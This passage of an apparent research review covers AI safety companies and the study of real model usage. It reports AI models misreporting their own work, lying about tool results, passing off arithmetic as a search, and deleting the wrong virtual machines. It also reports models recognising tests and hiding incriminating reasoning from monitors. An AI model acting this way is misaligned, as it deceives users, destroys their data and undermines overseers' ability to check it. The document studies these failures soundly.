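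A blog is only a rough measure of how much research a company does. Stuhlmüller described a continuing project at Elicit on "world models", meaning explicit records of a body of evidence that people can inspect and a language model can update. For a cancer treatment, the record might be a diagram of the biological events that have to happen in order. For a company's plans, it might be a spreadsheet of features, users and revenue. The hard part is keeping several such records consistent with one another, which Stuhlmüller said Elicit hadn't solved. The project is recognisably related to Ought's research, but Elicit has published much less of it for other alignment researchers to use or criticise.

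Stuhlmüller's guess in 2022 looks partly right. Unlike the nonprofit, the company can't begin with a problem that won't pay. Its founders still worry about the tension. Stuhlmüller said in 2026 that a company that only tried to improve its user metrics would probably fail to improve how people reason. But Ought had already moved from deep arguments to placebos and participant numbers while it was a nonprofit. It's also unclear whether donors would have supported it long enough for it to return to deep arguments.

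### Does Elicit still supervise the process?

Elicit still controls the steps of its research process, but other companies train most of the models that carry them out, largely on outcomes.

This differs from Elicit's earlier position. In October 2023, Elicit said it preferred transparent systems made of limited components to "large black-box models", with people directly supervising the steps. In January 2025, Elicit's *Against RL* argued that reinforcement learning was at best an intermediate stage on the way to safe superintelligence and at worst "an incredibly unsafe dead end". The essay objected that reinforcement learning gets little from each example, tends to make a model's reasoning harder to read and encourages reward hacking.

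The essay illustrated the first complaint with a new feature that few people use. A good product manager would ask whether users never wanted it, whether its design was confusing, or whether it worked worse after release than in testing. They would learn a lot from one failure, including which conclusions not to draw. Reinforcement learning instead makes a simple, fixed adjustment. The essay called for training in which a system reasons about what to learn from the evidence, but offered no working method.

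Within about three months, Elicit began rebuilding its product around AI agents, models that can plan and carry out long tasks. Stuhlmüller acknowledged in the 2026 interview that "all the models are outcome trained". He described an informal test in which Elicit's team asked Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, then asked how many they had really analysed. The typical reply politely admitted that it hadn't been 100. He thought this happened because developers train models to produce convincing results, and a reader who saw only the finished analysis wouldn't have noticed. He didn't give separate results for the three systems, so the test doesn't show that Elicit avoids the problem.

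Elicit's remedy is a small programming language. An agent reads the user's question and writes a program in it, such as "screen all these papers, then extract the following data from each one that passes". Ordinary software runs the program and calls a model for each paper. The agent can still write a bad program, but it can't stop after paper 30. Byun said this meant that document 9,999 would go through the same process as document 5.

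A tool can run every step as planned and still get some of them wrong. In May 2026 Elicit reported that its screening of abstracts caught 97% of relevant papers and correctly rejected 93% of irrelevant ones. Suppose a search returns 5,000 papers, of which 100 are relevant. At those rates, Elicit would wrongly discard 3 relevant papers and keep 343 irrelevant ones. It gives a reason and a supporting quotation for each decision, so users can look for mistakes, but few people will read thousands of these explanations.

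Elicit's founders have also become less sure that reading through a model's steps is the best way to check them. Byun said they had learned from ICE, Ought's program for tracing a model's work, that going through a long record in order was slow, and that it was often better to check whether the conclusions were consistent with one another or how much they would change if an input changed. Stuhlmüller suggested that an answer could come with a "certificate", evidence that the system did the right reasoning even if nobody watched it. A formal proof does this in mathematics, but he thought less exact fields had hardly begun to develop an equivalent.

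He still argued that the process matters most when the answer is that something doesn't exist. A system can prove that some paper refutes a claim by showing you the paper, but to prove that none does, it has to show that its search would have found one if one existed. But he now considered it an open question how much to check the process and how much to check the output. In 2022, supervising the process had been Ought's main position on alignment.

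The reasons for this change seem to be mostly technical. Models got better, the records of their work got longer, and Elicit's founders didn't want a rigid system that wasted what the new models could do. No document or account shows that customers pushed Elicit towards outcome-trained models, so the third requirement isn't met here. Ought already relied on a large OpenAI model while it was a nonprofit.

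But the difference matters for alignment, because Ought had hoped to train each part only for a narrow task, and giving a general model a narrow task doesn't change what it learned in training. Elicit still does some fine-tuning, mostly to make large jobs cheaper, but it isn't trying to train its own model to reason well.

Customers have their own reasons to want to see the steps behind an answer. Researchers who review all the evidence on a medical question often follow PRISMA 2020, a set of guidelines that requires them to document their searches and their reasons for excluding papers. Elicit cites its "long-held beliefs" in process supervision as a reason to buy its product for these reviews. This supports Ought's earlier hope that people would choose transparent systems out of self-interest.

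AI laboratories show much less sign of following Elicit's example. Stuhlmüller thought that Anthropic had recently released a similar feature for structured workflows, though he hadn't followed it closely. He guessed that laboratories put little effort into judging whether a model's process was sound, as opposed to whether its final answer looked like an expert's.

### Three other ways to combine a company and an agenda

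Luthien, Conjecture and Goodfire also hoped that being a company would help them make AI safer. Luthien (2026) announced that it would stop being a nonprofit. Conjecture (2022) was a for-profit company from the start. Goodfire described its early plans in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* (April 2025) and its later plans in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* (February 2026).

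| | Founding plan | Product | Customers | Agenda in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luthien | A nonprofit supported by grants | Safety tools for AI coding agents | None named when it converted | Release products while companies are adopting coding agents |
| Conjecture | Sell products so that alignment research can grow quickly | At first, a speech-to-text tool | No clear commercial success early on | Build a new kind of AI system that people can control |
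| Goodfire | Work out how neural networks function and turn the findings into a platform | Ember, then a "model design environment" | Partners include Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic and Microsoft | Control what models learn in training, and learn science from them |

### Luthien and the limits of public benefit status

Luthien converted for practical reasons. It had joined the January to April 2026 programme at Seldon Lab, a start-up accelerator that accepts only for-profit companies. It complained that grants arrived more slowly than the market was moving, and it was still waiting for the US tax authorities to make donations tax-deductible. Luthien said it had contacted all its funders and dealt with each existing grant individually. Unlike Ought, it didn't need to sell any technology, because the founders had assigned their intellectual property directly to the new company.

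To protect its mission, Luthien gave its founders shares with seven times the usual voting rights. If all other shares carry one vote, founders who own a fraction *f* of the company have a majority whenever

7*f* > 1 − *f*

or, in other words, whenever they own more than an eighth of it. Investors could hold 87% of Luthien and still lose every vote to its founders. This is strong protection against investors, but it doesn't protect the research from the founders themselves, who might also come to prefer sales. Both have signed pledges committing them to the mission.

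Luthien's charter also provides for a director chosen by a separate "Mission Guardian" body, which Luthien compares to the trust that elects directors at Anthropic. But Luthien put off the appointment without setting a deadline, so that it could adapt the structure as it grew. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that announced its own conversion in January 2026, went further. According to Luthien, Apollo reserved two board seats for independent directors who represent the mission, hired an outside firm to value its intellectual property, and paid the nonprofit a fair price for that property.

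These extra arrangements matter because public benefit status is a fairly weak safeguard by itself. Luthien incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to weigh the public purpose. In an unlisted company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. Former donors and members of the public who are worried about AI can't sue, so if the founders and investors all agree to cut safety research, nobody who objects can take them to court.

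The status is more useful to directors who want to keep the research going. It gives them legal cover to spend money on work that may never earn anything, which an investor might otherwise challenge. It doesn't oblige the company to protect any particular project.

Luthien's reasons for becoming a company are better documented than the effect on its research, which is the reverse of the usual case. It stated openly that the accelerator's rules and the speed of the market led it to convert. But changing its legal form didn't necessarily change its research agenda, and its announcement doesn't identify any research it planned as a nonprofit and then dropped. Less than a year after the conversion, there is too little evidence to tell whether commercial pressure has changed its research.

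### Conjecture's search for the right investors

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in 2022. They thought selling products was the best way to raise money quickly while keeping as much freedom as possible to expand alignment research. Conjecture argued that appealing to many investors would make it easier to choose "ones that support our mission". Its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

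Choosing sympathetic investors can protect the research well while plenty of investors are interested. A company that is running out of money has less choice, so this protection is weakest when the company most needs it.

Outside critics of Conjecture estimated that about a third of its team was working on products. They thought its speech-to-text tool was easy to use but no more powerful than free alternatives, and they doubted that it had succeeded commercially. If they were right, the product was taking people away from research without yet paying for more of it. But they made these judgments soon after the tool's release and hadn't seen a detailed evaluation of it.

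Conjecture's research also shifted from a strong interest in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to "cognitive emulation", which means building AI that reasons in ways people can follow. *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* gives the example of a system that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Process supervision has a similar goal. By March 2026, according to a copy of its home page kept by Longterm Wiki, Conjecture was describing its work as "a new AI architecture" for safe development and inviting visitors to request a demonstration.

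Conjecture's plan and its change of course are documented, but the reason for the change is not. Sales could have been the reason, since a system that people can understand might be easier to sell than a paper on interpretability. Such a system would also be safer, so Conjecture could have changed course without any customer in mind. Without sales figures or an account from someone involved in the decision, it would be a mistake to count Conjecture as a company whose product changed its research.

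### Should Goodfire train models on what it finds inside them?

Goodfire has much more money than the other two. It raised $50 million in April 2025, from investors that included Anthropic, and another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. It researches interpretability, and its tools have uses well outside AI safety. For example, Goodfire examined a model built by the company Prima Mente and found a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease.

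In 2025, Goodfire mainly promised customers that they could look inside a model and adjust it. In February 2026, it said it was starting to put more energy into training. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, explains the idea. Developers currently train a model, test it, change the training and try again, with little idea of what each example is teaching the model. McGrath wants to use interpretability to see what a model is about to learn from an example and then let it learn only part of that.

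He gives the example of a text in which a model solves simple arithmetic problems while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts would make the model better at arithmetic but also make it talk like a pirate all the time. Goodfire breaks the proposed update to the model into labeled parts, perhaps one for arithmetic and another for pirate speech. A developer could then keep the arithmetic and reject the rest. Just deleting the pirate part doesn't work, because the model learns the same habit another way during training, so Goodfire is developing subtler methods. For alignment, a second model might use a list of principles to select which parts of an update to accept.

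Some alignment researchers worry about using interpretability tools to train models, because interpretability is one of the few ways to check whether a model is hiding something. If developers train a model until a tool detects no problems, the model may learn to evade detection while keeping the bad behaviour. The developers would then have lost an independent check, possibly without realising it. One critic on a public forum argued that Goodfire would probably make interpretability harder overall.

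McGrath's answer in the essay draws on work in which Goodfire says it halved hallucinations in one language model. Goodfire used a probe, a small program that looks for signs of a behaviour in a model's internal activity, and rewarded the model when the probe found no sign of a hallucination. It ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training could change what it wrote but couldn't rearrange the internal activity the probe read. After billions of words' worth of training, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model as well as in the frozen one.

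This is good evidence that the danger isn't inevitable. Still, a model that makes up facts isn't necessarily trying to avoid detection, and a more capable model that was trying to might be much harder to catch. McGrath conceded that using the same tools for training and testing was "a real tension", and suggested reserving some interpretability methods for testing. In the forum discussion, he said he wouldn't endorse the technique for a risky training run at a leading laboratory until there was a strong solution to this problem. He also committed Goodfire not to work on self-improving superintelligence. The critic welcomed both statements.

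The critic and McGrath disagreed about whether money was driving the research. The critic expected the companies training the most powerful models to be Goodfire's natural customers, and couldn't see how else it would satisfy its investors. McGrath replied that these companies would be terrible customers, because there are very few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and they could easily build the technology themselves. Another researcher had noticed that Goodfire's publicised work with customers didn't involve training models on interpretability, and had the impression that such training was only one of several directions at Goodfire and wasn't crucial to its profits. McGrath confirmed this.

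Goodfire's publicity makes training sound more central than that. Its February 2026 announcement calls the design of models the "first pillar" of its work, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam, presents it as a new pillar of Goodfire's research. The podcast Latent Space, after interviewing two other employees, described post-training as Goodfire's "first big wedge", apparently meaning its way into the market. In 2025, Goodfire said it was speeding up its research through joint projects with developers of frontier models. McGrath may well be right about Goodfire's present sales, but a start-up's investors care more about future sales.

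Even so, Goodfire doesn't pass the three-part test. Training was already among the possible uses of Ember in 2025, so the change was mainly one of emphasis. McGrath also gave a scientific reason for the change. Researchers have struggled to measure progress in interpretability, and testing whether their tools can make training produce the desired result gives them something definite to improve. Ought had made much the same argument for building Elicit.

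A former employee's account might show whether commercial considerations also played a part. The critic said Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, and that some of these agreements were secret. McGrath declined to discuss the details, but he accepted that this was a barrier to trusting Goodfire and said its default paperwork no longer included such agreements.

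## Do real conversations reveal failures that tests miss?

By early 2022 OpenAI had good evidence that the standard tests of language models didn't resemble what its customers did with them. The evidence came from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) took most of its prompts from customers of OpenAI's API trying out earlier versions on a web page, the Playground. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some of the prompts and ranked the models' answers to others.

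The contractors sorted the customers' prompts by purpose. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Only about 18% asked for classification or question answering, which public benchmarks favoured because a program can mark the answers automatically.

The mismatch affected training as well as testing. Ouyang and colleagues trained two other copies of GPT-3, one on FLAN and one on T0, which are public collections of benchmark tasks. Each copy saw about a million examples. On customers' prompts, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. RLHF doesn't explain the whole gap, because a model trained only to imitate contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts also beat both. InstructGPT had an advantage because it had trained on the same kind of prompt, though from different customers, but those prompts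 were also the relevant ones for predicting how the product would do.

The prompts were less informative about harm. The researchers first had contractors mark answers that might be harmful, but stopped because this took too much guesswork about how people would use the answers. The study used prompts from the Playground, where people experimented with the models, and left out customers' live applications, so OpenAI couldn't see what happened after people got their answers.

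### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer that's about to release a model needs to know how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI estimates this by replaying past ChatGPT conversations, a method that it published in June 2026 and calls deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of conversations with the current model and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
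2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add anything new to the list, fix a grading method for each kind, count how often each one occurs, and freeze the results as a forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare.

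The predicted rate of a behaviour is the share of regenerated replies that show it:

predicted rate = K / N

Here N is the number of replies and K is the number that the grader flags. To avoid zeros, the researchers add half to K and one to N. They then compare the predicted rate with the actual one using a multiplicative error:

error = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

The error is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller. If the forecast is 10 in 100,000 and the actual rate is 15, the error is 1.5, and a perfect forecast scores 1. Ratios suit rare behaviours better than differences do, because a rise from 1 to 20 in 100,000 is less than 0.02 percentage points but makes the behaviour 20 times as common.

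### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). Eleven involved disallowed content, such as hate or the encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine involved dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

They compared the forecasts with one of OpenAI's usual tests, which covers only disallowed content and uses difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Over all 27 cases, including those where little changed, the simulation got 20 right and the difficult prompts 16.

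Three of the difficult prompts' six misses involved extremist content. All four models scored 0% for extremist replies on that test, so it predicted no change each time. In real use, the rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. Some of these figures must be based on only a handful of replies, but the test clearly could no longer distinguish between the models. The simulation's one miss was disallowed sexual content, which it predicted would fall with GPT-5.2 but which rose by a factor of 1.7. The difficult prompts' prediction for this category was also wrong.

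The researchers also compared their simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that every behaviour would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. The forecasts were more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The result for the 11 categories is less impressive than it sounds, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong where there was a large change, and a developer can't know beforehand which categories those will be.

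Some of the individual forecasts were very good and some were poor. The rates here are per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
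| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

GPT-5.4 misreported what its tools had done in about one reply in 480, more than three times as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation had forecast this almost exactly.

The poor forecast for emotional dependence may be due to simulating only one reply. The new model writes that reply, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. In real use, GPT-5.4 would have written every reply to the user, and dependence could build up over many replies. This is only a guess, because the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in early experiments.

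Williams and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their own trial. They registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made its final forecasts without seeing the results, but too late to inform the release. After seeing the outcomes, the team found that it had miscalculated the rates implied by the difficult prompts. With this corrected, the simulation led in six of the nine comparable categories, down from eight.

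The check after release has a further problem: the same grader, GPT-5 Thinking, counts misbehaviour in both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses half of all lies in both sets, the forecast will still look accurate. A good match therefore shows that the replayed conversations resemble real ones, but the counts could still be wrong.

Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI used replayed GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate how the new model would behave. In its safety report on the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation so much since then. Such changes are understandable while a method is new, but this approach is better than an ordinary test because its forecasts can be checked, and OpenAI will have to keep the method unchanged long enough to check them.

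### Calculator hacking and other surprises

Forecasting the rate of a known behaviour is easier than noticing a new one. OpenAI wasn't tracking calculator hacking when it first appeared in GPT-5.1. In calculator hacking, the model does arithmetic in the browser and passes it off as a search. Williams and colleagues knew of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic across these releases.

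The automated search would have caught this behaviour, but the researchers ran it only after they knew the behaviour existed and was fairly common. They call the result limited evidence of how sensitive the search is, which seems right. The case does show why replaying ordinary requests can help, because somebody has to imagine a failure before they can write a test for it, and few people would have imagined this one.

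The method also made its worst forecast on calculator hacking. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any difference in the rates had to come from the simulated setting. That setting explained most of the largest errors. The replays had run on different software from the real product, a mismatch OpenAI says it has since fixed. With a perfect copy of the real setting, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

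OpenAI reported a median error of 1.5 across all its forecasts, but acknowledged that occasional large errors make the method harder to trust. If the simulation predicts a sudden rise in some behaviour, the developer has to work out whether the model or the simulation caused it.

### How rare can a failure be?

Even a perfect simulation can find only what turns up in the sample. If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is

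1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations (*p* = 0.00003) has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000, since 1 − (0.99997)^100,000 ≈ 0.95.

That's the chance that the sample contains the failure, but the automated search also has to recognise it. If it recognises only one case in five, the chance of finding the failure falls to about 45%. Measuring how common the failure is takes even more data. A sample of 100,000 conversations would contain three cases on average, but could easily contain one or six. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

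Williams and colleagues used similar reasoning when they searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. Assuming their search would catch anything that appeared at least ten times, they could be fairly confident that no new kind was more common than about 0.003%. But in a product that writes 100 million replies a day, a behaviour at that rate would occur 3,000 times a day.

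Severe failures may be much rarer. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million would have about a 10% chance of containing it, while a product with 100 million conversations a day would produce it about ten times daily. The researchers suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where trouble is likely, then correcting the estimate for that bias. They also say developers still need tests aimed at rare, severe failures.

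A larger sample of conversations won't include requests that people haven't made yet. When OpenAI was developing InstructGPT, customers rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions, so OpenAI had to ask its contractors to write the first ones. People will also ask a much more capable model for things they never asked of its predecessor, and replaying the predecessor's conversations can't show how the new model will handle those requests.

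### Can the model tell that it's a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI's alignment researchers write that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer as it gets better at detecting them.

Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed recorded conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each one was real use or a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that somebody was testing its alignment. Finally, they searched the same reasoning for "metagaming", which means any reasoning about how people might oversee the model.

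| | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The model recognized the traditional tests mostly by their format. In its reasoning, it often cited exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Real conversations contain few such clues. When the model mistook real use for a test, the user was often quizzing it to see what it could do or asking for help with schoolwork.

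This is strong evidence that real prompts look less like tests than artificial ones do. Deployment simulation doesn't have this advantage over every other test, though. OpenAI says that many of its existing tests also use prompts from real traffic and don't have this problem. The simulation improves on those tests by replaying a representative sample instead of the hardest cases.

The experiment also had GPT-5.2 continue conversations that GPT-5.2 had started. In an actual forecast, a new model continues conversations that an older one started, and it might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. These figures don't show how often that happens.

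The problem has become more serious with newer models. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 and found that it often recognised the tests. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". More realistic prompts should help with this, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI's graders read the chain of thought to catch deception, so even a realistic simulation could undercount deception.

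### Replaying the work of coding agents

An ordinary chat is fairly easy to replay, since the model mostly produces text. A coding agent also edits files, runs commands and sends network requests, sometimes hundreds of times in one session. If an unreleased model did this on live systems, the test could cause the damage it was meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses. To keep these realistic, they gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. They then showed an AI judge a real session and a simulated one, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of the extra material, and 49.5% of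 the time when it had all of it, almost the same as guessing. For GPT-5.6, with a newer judge, OpenAI reported 42%, so the simulation had become somewhat easier to spot.

Even so, the GPT-5.6 simulation gave a useful warning. It predicted that the model would more often take actions that users wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. When OpenAI monitored its employees' actual use of the model, it saw increases of similar size. In one case, a user gave the model permission to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others, killed their running processes and may have destroyed unsaved work.

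OpenAI released GPT-5.6 with advice to supervise its coding work, and said that reducing this behaviour was a major focus of its research. OpenAI reported that in its next simulation, on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as many times as GPT-5.6.

This is the clearest example here of realistic use affecting what a laboratory studies, and the effect seems good. But the sessions came from employees, so a laboratory with no customers could collect the same kind of data if its own staff used the model for enough real work.

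### Unhappy users as a clue

A simulated conversation stops at the model's reply, so it leaves out the user's response, which in real conversations is often the first sign that something went wrong. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used these responses to look for failures at OpenAI without deciding in advance what they would be.

AI judges read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it and picked out those in which the user's mood got worse. They assessed whether ChatGPT had caused this, quoted the evidence and grouped similar cases. Conversations in which the mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

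In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows without making a backup. The user ran it and reported that all their data was gone. A grader that saw only ChatGPT's reply would have struggled to tell that it was wrong. Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT kept saying it was working in the background, which it couldn't do.

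Sheahan also checked whether the judges could detect differences that people had already noticed. Given only the conversations, the judges found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o and was less colloquial, which matches complaints that it seemed less warm. On a separate set of expert-labelled conversations, GPT-5 was a better judge than the older models o3 and o1, so this kind of search may improve as models do. It probably wouldn't have worked well much before 2025.

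"Twice as likely" is hard to interpret without knowing how common violations are. If 1% of other conversations contain one, 98% of conversations in which the user's mood worsens still contain none. That's acceptable when the method is only used to decide where to look first, as OpenAI does. Sheahan notes that the models aren't trained on users' mood.

The method also depends on the user seeming unhappy. ChatGPT helped somebody polish a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges noticed only because the message was so full of distress that the user seemed distressed too, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". They might have missed it if the message had been cheerful. They might also miss sycophancy, one of the failures a popular product is most likely to have, because a user who is being flattered may seem happy.

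### Searching conversations without reading them

Anthropic built Clio, later renamed Anthropic Insights, to study Claude's conversations without having people read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain how it works in *Clio*. A model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted Claude to do, and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar answers, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and another model removes any whose summaries still contain private information. Analysts see the groups and their sizes but not the conversations.

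To test Clio, the researchers made up almost 20,000 conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. It costs about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations.

Clio is particularly good at finding misuse that looks harmless in any single conversation. Anthropic noticed a large group of conversations from many accounts, all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them.

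Clio also exposed mistakes in the filters that flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score how worrying each conversation was, and looked for groups where the score didn't match what the filters flagged. The filters often wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and advice on job applications, the latter perhaps because résumés are full of personal details. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Someone writing tests in advance probably wouldn't have thought of all of these.

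Most of these findings concern how people used Claude or how well the filters worked, so they bear more on misuse than on alignment. Researchers can also use the tool to study Claude's own behaviour, but the answers depend heavily on how they word their questions. Anthropic admits that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the original conversations. Its own staff rewrite their questions many times over several weeks, which wasn't practical for the outside researchers who tried the tool in 2026.

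Like the simulation, Clio handles rare events poorly because it shows only patterns that recur across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour never happens.

Clio's privacy protections make this worse because they deliberately hide small groups. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace the results to individual accounts. This makes sense for catching spammers, since enforcement needs the most detail, but it also makes enforcement the least private use of Clio. Even in ordinary use, Clio's privacy protection has been tested repeatedly but has no mathematical guarantee. A later paper, *CLIOPATRA* (2026), examines ways to extract private information from this kind of summary.

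### Whose conversations are missing?

Each of these methods leaves out some real use. In their main study, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Temporary Chats, OpenAI's employees and the coding product Codex. They also excluded all conversations with attached files, because their software couldn't process them.

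Their results are therefore most reliable for casual text conversations that people don't mind sharing. People may well switch to a Temporary Chat for their most sensitive questions, where bad advice could do the most harm. Conversations with attached files are often about work, where a false claim to have finished a task could be expensive. Without these conversations, it's impossible to tell whether the true rates of misbehaviour are higher or lower.

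Rates can also vary a good deal within the conversations the study did include. The typical behaviour's rate changed more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although product updates during those weeks may be partly responsible. The researchers sampled from long periods and concluded that the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts. The same method also works on public conversations, though less accurately (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*).

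Studies of real conversations most consistently leave out business customers. Ouyang and colleagues excluded data from companies' live applications in 2022, and Tamkin and colleagues left business and API customers out of their published results, although Anthropic did run Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations. Companies have good reasons to keep their data private, and it makes sense for a laboratory that wants their business to agree.

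People who do share their data may not expect an unreleased model to answer their old questions again. In 2022 a notice reminded Playground users that OpenAI could train on their prompts. For deployment simulation, OpenAI relied on a general setting about improving its models and removed identifying details before replaying conversations. The terms can also change after people start using a product. When Anthropic first announced Clio, it wrote that its models "are not trained on user conversations by default", but the current announcement page omits that line.

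## What happens when customers' reactions train the model?

The studies of real conversations mostly used customers' data to find out how a model behaves, but a developer can also train the model to get better reactions from customers. Some of the most detailed public evidence on this comes from Meta and the coding-tool company Cursor. Neither built its product to do alignment research, so their experiments are evidence about how this kind of training works, but not about how a product affects an organisation founded for safety.

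### How a heart becomes a reward

Users of Meta's chatbot leave a Love reaction on about one reply in a thousand, by holding a finger on the reply and choosing a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* explains why Meta's researchers chose such a rare signal. Hearts are easy to interpret, a product of Meta's size collects plenty of them, and new users who left more of them were more likely to stay. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. These are correlations, so they don't show that getting more hearts would help a chatbot keep more users.

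The reward model learned to predict hearts from a million examples, each with a reply and up to ten turns before it. A reply without a heart counted as a negative example, although the user may have liked it and not bothered to react. The researchers raised the share of hearts in the examples to 10%, because with the natural share a model could have been right 99.9% of the time by never predicting a heart.

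Next, the researchers trained the chatbot. It wrote four replies to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the training made replies like the best one more likely. There were three kinds of score, each with its own set of prompts. One was for hearts, and the other two, for helpfulness and safety, came from reward models that had learned from expert annotators. The researchers kept the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and on safety at 0.3 in every version, so they could see the effect of changing only the weight on hearts.

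| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in hearts is about 280 extra hearts per million prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of 187 to 374, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The moderate version's 9.7% increase is less certain, with an interval of 7 to 187 extra hearts. Both calculations treat every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned versions by user and one user can leave many hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

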